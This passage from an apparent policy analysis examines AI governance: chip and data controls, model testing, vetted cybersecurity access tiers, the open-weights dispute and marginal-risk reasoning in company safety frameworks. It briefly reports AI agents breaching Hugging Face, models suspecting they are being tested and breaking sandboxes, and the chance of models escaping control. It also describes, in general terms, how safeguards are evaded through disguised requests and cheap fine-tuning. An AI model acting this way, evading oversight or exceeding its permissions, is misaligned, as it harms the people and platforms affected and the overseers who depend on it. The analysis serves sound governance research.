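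| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of chip production; training across many small clusters; failure of restrictions on research; society's dependence on AI and support for it; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Successful evasion of chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal of inspections; weak deterrence and enforcement |

He would prevent the training of dangerous models because he thinks containing them afterwards may be impossible. During training, developers normally copy a model onto many different chips. The parameters of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, so someone could easily hide a copy, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a handful, so to contain it, governments would have to monitor small clusters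 everywhere instead of a limited number of large ones.

The public release of GLM-5.3 supports this argument. But to prevent the training of a dangerous model, governments must recognise the danger beforehand. Barnett accepts that nobody can reliably predict a system's capabilities before training, or when it will become too late to restrain AI. He concludes that governments should act early. A critic could answer that an early ban would also stop many useful models that would never have harmed anyone. Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" adds to this problem, because it includes models that could be modified to cause catastrophic harm or could substantially help to develop a more dangerous successor.

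The regime also depends on monitoring technology that is not ready. Ansari assesses 20 ways of monitoring or controlling chips and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Cloud companies already keep billing records that reveal large training runs. Software has identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy in cooperative data centres, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Meters built into chips would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread.

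Those estimates total 5.5 to 8 years. If efficiency improved threefold a year, a capability that needs 10^26 operations today would need 2.4 × 10^23 after 5.5 years and 1.5 × 10^22 after 8 years. This is why Barnett wants to restrict research as well as chips.

### Cost, intrusion and concentration of power

Barnett says that the steps he recommends for now, such as tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them, would cost relatively little. Some American legislators already favour part of this programme. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) mentions Senate proposals that would ask the Commerce Department to track AI chips after export. The full regime would require a much greater sacrifice, because people would lose whatever benefits stronger models might have brought. If governments did not trust the monitoring, they might have to switch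 chips off altogether, and people would lose the use of existing models too.

The regime would also be intrusive, since inspectors might need access to military data centres and officials might regularly interview AI researchers about their work. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite their deep distrust of each other. But data centres, unlike nuclear missiles, have ordinary commercial uses, so inspectors could learn the secrets of many businesses.

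Sastry and colleagues warn that control over compute can also concentrate power. Barnett's advice could have this effect, because he wants governments to limit small buyers' purchases of chips and encourage those buyers to rent from cloud companies instead. The largest cloud companies, and the governments that supervise them, could then decide who may develop AI.

To reduce these risks, Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments leave small-scale computing alone, review their controls regularly and give those affected procedural protection. The first recommendation is hard to reconcile with Barnett's regime, which has to cover smaller and smaller clusters as training becomes more efficient, unless governments can also halt the research behind those gains. Someone who expects a catastrophic model within a few years may accept that intrusion. It is much harder to justify as a response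 to today's hacking tools, because the regime would leave existing models in use.

Export controls could also make the regime harder to achieve. Sastry and colleagues list "decoupling" among the risks of compute governance. If China responds by building a separate supply chain, there will be more factories to monitor, and the Chinese government may be less willing to accept American inspectors.

### Data as an input

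Controls on data may help most with the small specialised models that compute thresholds miss. They can also make a large general model less dangerous. A developer can leave documents about dangerous biology out of the training set, so the model never learns their contents directly. A model that is only trained to refuse dangerous questions still has the knowledge, and someone who removes the refusals from an open-weight copy can use that knowledge. With a filtered model, that person would also have to find the missing documents and train the model on them.

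Filtering therefore makes the open-weight route harder, and it makes distillation less useful because a teacher model cannot pass on facts it never learned. But a user who already has the documents can include them in a prompt, and a model with a search tool may find them itself. Filtering thus hinders an amateur who does not know what to look for more than it hinders a trained biologist. It also affects only the models of developers who do it. It seems poorly suited to preventing hacking, because models learn to attack and repair software from the same code and reports of past flaws.

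Another option is to restrict biological data before any developer can use it. A public database could keep most of its records open but allow only vetted researchers to see the small part that links genetic changes to how easily a disease spreads or how severe it is. This would mainly affect people who want to build a specialised biological model or improve a general one with the restricted data. Biden's lower threshold for biological models would have required developers to tell officials about a model, but would not have restricted the data they could use.

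Restrictions on access to data work best when nobody has published the data yet. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* notes that many specialised models trained on extensive scientific databases are already available. Nobody can recall the copies of a database that people have already downloaded. Vetting would also slow some research on vaccines and treatments, especially for scientists at lesser-known institutions. A government with its own laboratories could produce the restricted data itself, so restrictions would do more to stop small groups than states.

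## What can controls on models and on access to them still achieve?

After training a model with a dangerous capability, a developer can still test it, protect its weights, build in safeguards and decide whether to publish it. A developer that keeps the weights private can also choose its customers. These measures apply only to the developer's own model, so they cannot stop people from using a similar model that another company has released.

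| Model control | What it can close | What it leaves open | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation before release | Nothing directly, but it guides the other decisions | Abilities that users add later | It can repeat a test, but a mistaken open release is permanent |
| Protection of weights | Theft and leaks of this model | Training, distillation and other developers' models | It can change its security at any time, but cannot undo a leak |
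| Built-in safeguards | Misuse by people who cannot get past them | Other models, and altered copies of this one | Yes for a closed model; on a published copy, users decide |
| Withholding weights | Private use and modification of this model | Theft, distillation and other open-weight models | It can publish later, but cannot withdraw a published model |

### Testing before release

Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, outside groups including AISI and the research organisation METR tested the underlying model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Such tests help a company decide which safeguards a model needs and whether to release it, but they don't by themselves close any route to a dangerous capability.

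Goemans and colleagues argue that tests of a model will miss more as gains from outside the model grow, because testers can measure it only with the tools, computing power and data they have. A correct result may therefore be wrong six months later, even if nobody has changed the model.

Another difficulty is that Mythos 5.2 and its public counterpart, Fable 5.2, voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. This uncertainty matters more for what a model might do unprompted than for what a criminal could get it to do.

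Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers assess what someone with given resources could get from a model in a given time, rather than the most the model can do. They also suggest that developers work with governments on tests that use restricted data, retest released models when someone publishes a new technique, and try to forecast later gains. Forecasting looks most feasible for extra computation, where the gains follow fairly regular curves, and least feasible for secret assets.

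Retesting a closed model is useful because the company can tighten its safeguards or withdraw it, but a developer that has published a model's weights can do little more than warn people. For this reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers test the worst case before publication, by modifying the model as an attacker might and then measuring its abilities. The framework would also classify an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one. Three of its eight contributors work for Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, and the others work for Concordia AI, a safety organisation.

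### Rules for what people build on models

Goemans and colleagues propose rules for AI systems under which a company that sells a coding agent much more capable than its base model might have to test the agent and add safeguards. Most products built on models add nothing dangerous, and it would be hard to identify the few that do.

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines a similar problem, in which people who modify someone else's model can add abilities or weaken its safeguards, sometimes by accident. Governments could regulate these people directly, require the original developer to limit modifications, or rely on voluntary guidance and liability law. Williams and colleagues expect that rules on original developers will be necessary, and would add direct rules where modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. A company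 can limit modifications that customers make through its own service. Once it has published the weights, only direct rules on modifiers remain, and they would have to cover very many people in many countries.

Rules on organisations could require internal reporting channels, safety committees, or a licence to operate. They could also require a company to review a model again before letting customers run it for much longer on each task. Goemans and colleagues concede that such rules do little about open-weight models, may favour established companies, and can become mere paperwork. For AI agents, they suggest unique identifiers and limits on what an agent may access. Identifiers would help people trace an agent that a legitimate business had misconfigured, but a criminal running their own agent would have no reason to attach one.

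Goemans and colleagues address more than the objection that the base model still sets the limit. They also answer critics who call these alternatives premature or unworkable and expect them to spread resources thinly over a patchwork of schemes. They reply that governments that wait until model rules have clearly failed will have nothing ready. That is a good reason to study and prepare these measures, but it doesn't show that any of them would work. Several of the authors work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if others took on more of the responsibility, although Google's cloud business could face new duties too.

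### Protecting the weights

A company that prevents theft of its weights protects only its own model, so a moderate security standard for all companies can reduce the overall risk of theft more than excellent security at one. Suppose five companies have the same dangerous capability, and each has a 5 percent chance of losing its weights in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one set gets out is 23 percent. If one company made its security perfect, the chance would fall to 19 percent. If all five halved their risk, it would fall to 12 percent.

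How much a thief would gain by stealing a model depends on which open models already exist. A stolen copy of Mythos Preview might now add little for someone who has GLM-5.3, if the two are as close as their ExploitBench scores suggest. A stolen copy of GPT-6.2 Astra, which took over AISI's hardened network in every completed run, would add much more. Security therefore matters most for the few models that are well ahead of the open ones.

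### Safeguards in the model and around it

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and also run separate programs, called classifiers, that check users' requests and the model's answers. In Fable 5.2, classifiers block most biology research and high-risk hacking tasks such as writing exploits. People get past safeguards by disguising their requests or, where they can alter the model, by retraining it.

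A company can fix a weakness in a closed model's safeguards for all its users at once. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the classifiers, so only the safety training remains. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research in which safety training failed after a modification costing less than $0.20. Tse and colleagues report that methods meant to erase dangerous knowledge have often only hidden it, and they consider filtering the training data one of the most durable defences.

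Safeguards also hinder legitimate security work, because the code that proves a flaw is real may be the same code an attacker would use. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 blocks about 60 percent fewer hacking-related requests than its predecessor with no loss of protection. Both claims come from the company, but if they are right, many of the earlier blocks did nothing for security.

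Developers can also sell a narrow product instead of open-ended access. Business customers outside Anthropic's vetting programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a tool that scans code for flaws and tracks repairs. They get help with defence but can't give the model hacking tasks of their own choosing.

### Who gets the less restricted models

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer vetted users models with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's Project Glasswing began in April with about 50 participants, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google. In June Anthropic added 150 more, some in the power, water, healthcare and communications sectors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). In October it merged Glasswing into a broader Cyber Verification Program with three tiers, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic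 loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026). OpenAI's Daybreak program has two tiers.

| Tier | Who may apply | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Security teams, maintainers of open-source software, individual researchers | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations that test their own or clients' security | Authorised break-in tests and simulated attacks as well |
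| Anthropic: Specialized Access | A few organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids | The widest range of tests, with the fewest blocks |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Defensive work with fewer refusals on some general models |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Break-in tests and exploit development with specialised models |

Applicants have to prove who they are and explain how they will protect their access. OpenAI requires individuals to sign in with a physical security key, so a stolen password is not enough. It forbids customers to resell their access or build it into products for others, and it approves users separately for its strongest hacking model, GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic keeps users' data to look for misuse, with exceptions for some organisations. It works with the American government to review applicants for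 Specialized Access. By the end of November it had also opened Mythos 5.2 to verified American public-sector teams through Amazon's government cloud (Anthropic, *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden*, 2026).

The access tiers greatly affect what a user can do. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 ten simulated hacking operations, with five attempts at each. Without special access, its safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access they blocked 46, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access they blocked none, and the model completed 34. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a similar divide. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of a set of advanced hacking requests with ordinary access and 2.0 percent with Blue access. A specialised model available through Red access completed 95 percent.

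These results show that the safeguards stop someone who asks openly. They are much weaker evidence that the safeguards stop someone who disguises their purpose. A reported way around Fable 5's safeguards was one reason the Commerce Department gave for its order in June. An approved customer might also misuse their access or let someone else use it, and this risk grows with the number of customers, but the company can close such a customer's account.

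Both companies exclude individuals from the tiers for offensive testing. Some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). OpenAI has said that it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", CyberScoop reported, but it does decide some of this through its approval process. The researchers' complaint has become stronger since GLM-5.3 came out, because a refusal now hinders a law-abiding researcher more than a criminal who is willing to use any model.

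### What vetted defenders have found and repaired

Between April and July, Glasswing participants found at least 129,000 confirmed flaws in their own systems. Anthropic found about 5,500 more in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of all these flaws were of high or critical severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that the participants' total covers only 33 organisations and that over 9,300 patches had come out. That is about one patch for every 14 flaws, although a single patch can repair several.

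Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) had already identified repair as the bottleneck in May. Maintainers of open-source software had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Patching a serious flaw took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up.

Outsiders have questioned the open-source results. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that after five months Anthropic had reported only about a tenth of its 26,153 findings to maintainers. Its public ledger listed 202 as fixed, while its dashboard listed 421. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as serious and the maintainers 51.3 percent. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, but he took these figures from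 Anthropic's records. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, also complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. Anthropic withholds them because publishing them before the flaws are fixed would help attackers. The policy is sensible, but it means outsiders cannot check the claims for months.

Organisations that can repair their own code have done better. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Some of the benefit didn't require a restricted model. Business customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Opus 4.7, which was generally available.

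Later projects have put more effort into repair. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber helped it develop exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. It sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, which notes that there has been little independent verification. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote in November that fixes now seemed to be arriving faster than new reports, which he said "sounds lovely if true".

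There is no sign yet that attacks have fallen. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* cites Google figures showing that monthly disclosures of flaws more than doubled between January and October, and the number of flaws attackers exploited followed a similar trend. Exploitation might have grown even faster without the programmes, so these figures do not show whether the programmes have helped.

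### What cloud companies could see

When someone runs an open-weight model on rented machines, the model's developer can't see what they do with it, but the cloud company that owns the machines might. Goemans and colleagues consider three measures cloud companies could take: checking customers' identities, looking for dangerous content, and watching for unusual patterns of computation.

Identity checks would let investigators see who rented a machine, but a think tank has argued that they conflict with privacy rules. Content checks are easiest where the cloud company runs the model for the customer. An automated filter could keep and inspect logs only when it found strong signs of a specific misuse, such as work on a pathogen. Customers who rent bare machines and run their own software are harder to monitor. Checking their work without exposing all their data might require advances in confidential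 computing, which keeps data hidden while a machine processes it. Goemans and colleagues doubt that, even with such advances, monitoring on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable.

Patterns of computation reveal less about a customer's private business, but they may also reveal little about misuse. OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel cost $1.2 million, which might attract attention if an unknown customer spent it. The exploit that Anthropic's researchers built with GLM-5.3-Flash cost $20.40, which would be unlikely to stand out. A cloud company might therefore detect a huge search for flaws but miss an attack on a single target.

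The methods would work better together. If a filter flagged dangerous content just as a customer's use of computation jumped, the company would have grounds to inspect particular logs, unless it had already verified the customer as a security firm. But contracts and privacy law limit such inspections, and a customer could escape notice by dividing the work among cloud companies that don't share information, or by avoiding the cloud. Gomes points out that people already run compressed versions of open models on ordinary computers, although the largest models need more powerful machines.

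### The dispute over open weights

The first argument against publishing the weights of a dangerous model is that publication cannot be undone. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue in *Beyond the Binary* that licence terms are a weak substitute for control. The Chinese military allegedly used Meta's models even though their licence prohibited this. Tse and colleagues add that the developer can no longer watch for misuse or trace it to anyone. A skilled team can also remove the safeguards and publish the altered model, which people without those skills can then use.

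Supporters of open weights point to benefits that a closed service cannot fully provide. Researchers need the weights for some work on how models reach their answers, and outsiders can use them to check a developer's claims more thoroughly. Hospitals and security teams can keep confidential data on their own machines. Smaller companies can build on a strong model without paying to train one, which limits the power of the largest developers.

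Gomes is most concerned with countries that cannot train their own models. He cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips needed for AI. For many other countries, open-weight models are one of the few ways to run AI under their own control. The order to disable Fable 5 in June strengthens his argument because it showed that an American official can cut foreign users off from a closed model they depend on.

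Gomes also argues that restrictions push people towards unmonitored tools and foreign suppliers. He cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 percent of whom suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. This suggests that employees get around workplace bans, but employees looking for a convenient chatbot are weak evidence of how criminals would respond if a developer withheld its model's weights. His other evidence of evasion concerns smuggled chips, which also differ from withheld weights.

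His point about retraining is stronger. The cheap modification that removed safety training worked on a closed OpenAI model as well as an open one, because OpenAI sold a fine-tuning service. Restricting open weights would not have prevented that. However, a company can inspect the data customers submit for fine-tuning and stop offering the service if necessary, and it can do neither for copies of a model it has given away. Gomes would prefer chips that verify what people run on them, but the technology is years from wide use.

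The two sides are closer than this suggests. Özcan and colleagues would allow open releases if credible evidence shows the risks are manageable. Tse and colleagues would publish low-risk models in full, release riskier ones in stages or only to approved users, and suspend the most dangerous. They give GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. But Z.ai planned to publish the model's weights after only two weeks, while software companies usually get 90 days to repair a flaw before its finder makes it public. Two weeks may be enough to test a model, but not to repair most of the flaws it can find.

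The harder disagreement is about who decides whether to release a model. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A cautious developer can control access to a capability only until a less cautious one catches up.

### When a comparable open model exists

A refusal from a closed model can still stop casual users who do not know about GLM-5.3 or cannot get it running. Refusals will probably deter fewer people as others publish altered versions of GLM-5.3 and simpler software for running it.

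Monitoring still gives investigators evidence about anyone who keeps using a closed service, as some serious attackers have. According to Goemans and colleagues, the state-sponsored group that automated its hacking in 2025 built its system around Anthropic's Claude Code. Attackers have a reason to keep using closed models while those models are better at difficult work, and when they do, they leave account details and a record of their requests. An attacker who switches to an open model leaves no such record with the model's developer.

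Vetted defenders also keep an advantage as long as their models are stronger than the open ones. Anthropic says an unnamed security firm found that every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the flaws that Mythos 5.2 found and the firm confirmed. Once defenders repair those flaws, later attackers can't exploit them, whichever model they use.

Restrictions on closed models have much less effect on a group that can run and modify its own copy of GLM-5.3. The group loses only what closed models do better, such as adapting the php2shell exploit to a new server, and the release of a stronger open model could remove that advantage.

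## If others offer the same capability, is one more source harmless?

A criminal who can run GLM-5.3 without safeguards loses little when another company refuses to help him. That company might argue that withholding or safeguarding a capability in its own model changes little once a rival's model provides it. Several leading developers include some form of this argument in their safety policies. Whether it holds depends on who the users are, what the rival's model can do, and which risk the company is trying to reduce.

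### The argument at its strongest

Suppose two models write exploits equally well. Anyone can download the first, every would-be attacker knows about it, and it costs almost nothing to run. Safeguards on the second model would then prevent no attacks, because attackers would use the first. They would still hinder law-abiding researchers and cost money. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 percent. A company might protect more people by spending its safeguard money on software repairs.

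Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses to improve its safety measures while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The pause could then make the world less safe. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

Tse and colleagues apply similar reasoning to open-weight models. They think a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. They would therefore require the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and lighter checks for open models that are well behind.

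Biologists also sometimes reason that one more laboratory working with a virus adds relatively little risk if several already do, whereas work on a new pathogen adds a new danger. But Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that those laboratories operate under strict regulation. They also find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

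### Marginal risk depends on the baseline

The argument relies on marginal risk (the risk a model adds relative to a baseline) rather than absolute risk (the total). Companies often prefer to measure marginal risk because comparing two models is easier than estimating the probability of a rare catastrophe.

The choice of baseline can change the answer greatly. Suppose a criminal group has a 10.5 percent chance of carrying out a major attack if it can use a company's new model. The table compares this with the group's chance in four other situations, using invented figures.

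| Baseline | Group's chance at the baseline | Risk the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2% | 8.5 percentage points |
| The best models of 2023 | 3% | 7.5 points |
| The company's own last model | 9% | 1.5 points |
| The best competing model | 10% | 0.5 points |

The new model adds 17 times as much risk when measured against the first baseline as against the last. Both figures are correct. A company deciding whether to release the model today may want the figure for the last baseline, but a government deciding how well to protect hospitals and power stations needs to know how much risk AI has added in total.

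Companies can also use more than one baseline. Anthropic defines a dangerous ability to help develop new biological or chemical weapons by comparing a model with a world that has only the best AI of 2023. It considers competitors' models separately, when it decides whether to go ahead despite a high risk.

Other industries often compare new products with existing ones. European transport regulators use a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", which requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This standard differs from letting a company match its least careful competitor.

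### What the companies have written

Williams and her colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in London, reviewed this practice in October 2025. Thirteen organisations had published a safety framework by then, and at least six of these referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

| Company | How its 2025 framework used other models |
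|---|---|
| OpenAI | It could reduce safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones |
| Anthropic | It could reduce safeguards if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind | It could adjust security if public models with weaker security had similar capabilities |
| Meta | A model reached the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without it |
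| Microsoft | It considered what a model added to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | It considered what a model added to public research and existing tools |

The Microsoft and Amazon references are the least clear. Amazon gave internet search as its example of an existing tool and did not say whether rival AI models counted. Meta's test was much stricter than a requirement that a model add some risk. Under a literal reading, neither of two equally capable models would cross the threshold if either one would be enough for the attack.

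When OpenAI introduced its clause in April 2025, it said it would rigorously confirm that the risk had changed before making any adjustment, and would acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism.

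OpenAI announced a rewrite of the whole framework in August 2026, after its AI agents had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the 2025 framework to rate Astra's hacking ability "Critical", the highest level. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, the company has paused training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. So OpenAI has been willing to delay a model in a competitive market, whatever its clause would allow.

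Anthropic's position has changed more. In its first policy, in 2023, it considered loosening its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor bringing the world close to catastrophe. In October 2024 it extended this to any case where a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small, and promised to press the American government to regulate.

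GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that until 2026 Anthropic had also committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

The current version, in force since July, also sets out what Anthropic will do in three competitive situations.

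| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It clearly leads in developing a "highly capable" model | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models have strong safety measures | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

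"Highly capable" refers to models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, so the first two promises do not cover a model that is merely very good at hacking. The table also omits a close race in which some rivals have weak safeguards, the situation in which a company would be most tempted to relax its own. Anthropic has clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, but this does not commit it to pausing.

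In return, Anthropic has agreed to disclose more. If it considers the industry's total risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how that comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to encourage regulation. When the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Outsiders could at least examine the reasoning, although Anthropic may redact some of it.

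### Can a company know that its safeguards make no difference?

To rely on this argument, a company has to show that its rival's model is equally capable, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. Williams and colleagues found that the frameworks do not explain how companies would show this.

It is hard for a company to measure the capabilities of its own models, and harder to judge those of its rivals. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stronger protections, it was still unsure whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. Rivals' published scores may be incomplete or exaggerated, and even good tests can be misleading. For example, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench but later failed the php2shell task. A company that relaxed its safeguards because of the ExploitBench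 result could have offered attackers an ability that no open model yet provided.

A rival's safeguards are even harder to judge from outside. The rival may keep its monitoring secret, and testers may not notice if it has removed dangerous material from its training data. Open-weight models are easier to assess because anyone can download one and try to remove its safeguards. A company therefore has a better chance of proving that a capability is already available from an open model than from another closed service. But it has a commercial interest in concluding that its competitors are careless, so independent testers would be more convincing.

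Even if the company is right about the rival's model and safeguards, it must still consider how would-be attackers behave. Suppose there are a hundred of them. Sixty know about an unsafeguarded open model and can run it, and the other forty use only a famous commercial service. If that service drops its safeguards, the number with access to the capability rises from sixty to a hundred. The forty are probably less skilled, so harm may rise by less than two-thirds, but the safeguards were useful even though the capability was already available elsewhere.

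Two models may also be more dangerous together than either is alone. Someone could plan an attack with an open model that refuses nothing and ask a stronger closed model only for help with the difficult, innocent-looking parts. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers evaluate such interactions, because tests of individual models may understate the risk.

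The argument is much weaker for accidents. If a chatbot sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, the harm depends largely on how many people use it. Suppose a careless service has 10 million users and seriously harms one in a million of them, while a careful one has 40 million users and harms nobody. If the careful company adopts its rival's standards and no users switch, the expected number of victims rises from 10 to 50, even though the rival's product was already available.

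The argument also works poorly for AI systems that might escape human control. If each of two models has an independent 1 percent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99 percent, nearly double the risk from one model. Williams and colleagues add that escaped systems might make each other more dangerous.

Even for misuse, the existing model may not stay available, because a company can withdraw a closed model. Raman and colleagues therefore warn against comparing a new open-weight model only with models already available. Suppose a closed service has a weakness that lets criminals misuse it for two weeks. If another developer released an equally capable open model during those two weeks because the ability was already available, the release would make criminals' temporary access to that ability permanent.

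These objections still leave a case for relaxing particular safeguards. If a well-known open model performs a hacking task just as well, and refusals mostly obstruct defenders, a company may have good reason to allow that task. That would not justify relaxing its rules on biology or ending its monitoring for more serious attacks.

### How small increases add up

Suppose a company approves any model that increases the risk of a catastrophe by less than 5 percent relative to the best model already available. Ten developers each release a model that adds 3 percent. Every release passes, but the increases multiply:

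1.03^10 ≈ 1.34

Total risk has risen by 34 percent.

| Release | Increase over the previous model | Increase over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3% | 3% |
| 2nd | 3% | 6.1% |
| 5th | 3% | 15.9% |
| 10th | 3% | 34.4% |

A test with a fixed baseline would stop the second release, but with a moving baseline every release passes, and the risk doubles by the twenty-fourth. Williams and colleagues compare this to the fable of the frog that does not notice the water heating up. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of the same problem, which it calls "risk creep".

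Models that add nothing to a risk cannot add up to a larger one, but companies usually release new models because they are better in some way, and the policies allow increases that are "small" or not "meaningful". The importance of a 34 percent increase also depends on the starting point. It would raise an annual risk of 0.01 percent to about 0.013 percent, and one of 20 percent to about 27 percent. If a company reports only the relative increase, readers cannot tell these cases apart.

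In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen describe two baselines for measuring a model's marginal risk. One is a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, and the other is a post-AI baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. They found that developers did not consistently specify which one they used. With a post-AI baseline, each model can look safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. They recommend that developers name the baseline, disclose more about the factors behind a risk, and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptably high.

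But a fixed baseline can count against a release that would reduce today's risk. If a company wanted to replace an old model with one that is equally capable but much better protected, the new model could still fail the test when compared with 2023. Reporting both baselines would avoid this problem, since one shows how the release changes risk and the other shows how far total risk has risen.

Competition can also raise total risk suddenly. If one developer abandons its safeguards, several others may cite it as a reason to relax theirs. OpenAI has promised to remain more protective than the rival, but the weaker the rival's safeguards are, the further this promise lets OpenAI relax its own. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99 percent of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 50 percent, OpenAI could drop to 51 percent and still keep its promise, while the share of dangerous requests it let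 through rose from 1 to 49 percent. The separate condition about overall risk should prevent such a drop, but only if OpenAI judges that risk correctly.

Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that takes account of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic may be unable to prevent the risks a competitor poses, but the competitor can say the same about Anthropic, and each would then treat the other's conduct as fixed. A government with authority over both need not accept this excuse from either, which is one argument for uniform duties.

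### What European and Californian law exclude

Legislators have had to decide whether a danger should count if it is also available elsewhere. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can follow to help show compliance with the AI Act, includes a security commitment to protect models against theft. A model is exempt from this commitment if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose parameters anyone can download.

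This use of the argument is narrow because it relies on a thief having little reason to steal a model that is worse than a free one. The exemption does not apply to a model that is worse only than a closed rival or, as worded, to one that equals an open model. It also covers only security. Williams and colleagues think it is less clear whether companies may use competitors' models to justify weaker safeguards against misuse or accidents.

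"Inferior" could be difficult to apply, because a model may be worse than an open rival at most tasks but better at one dangerous one. A model's lag can also differ between hacking and general ability, as it did with GLM-5.2. A company should compare the dangerous capabilities separately before it uses the exemption, or it could leave the tool most useful to an attacker poorly protected.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) uses a different baseline. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that a model produces if the public can get substantially similar information from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A competitor's chatbot therefore doesn't count as an alternative source, though a textbook or website can. This is close to what Alaga and Chen call a pre-AI baseline.

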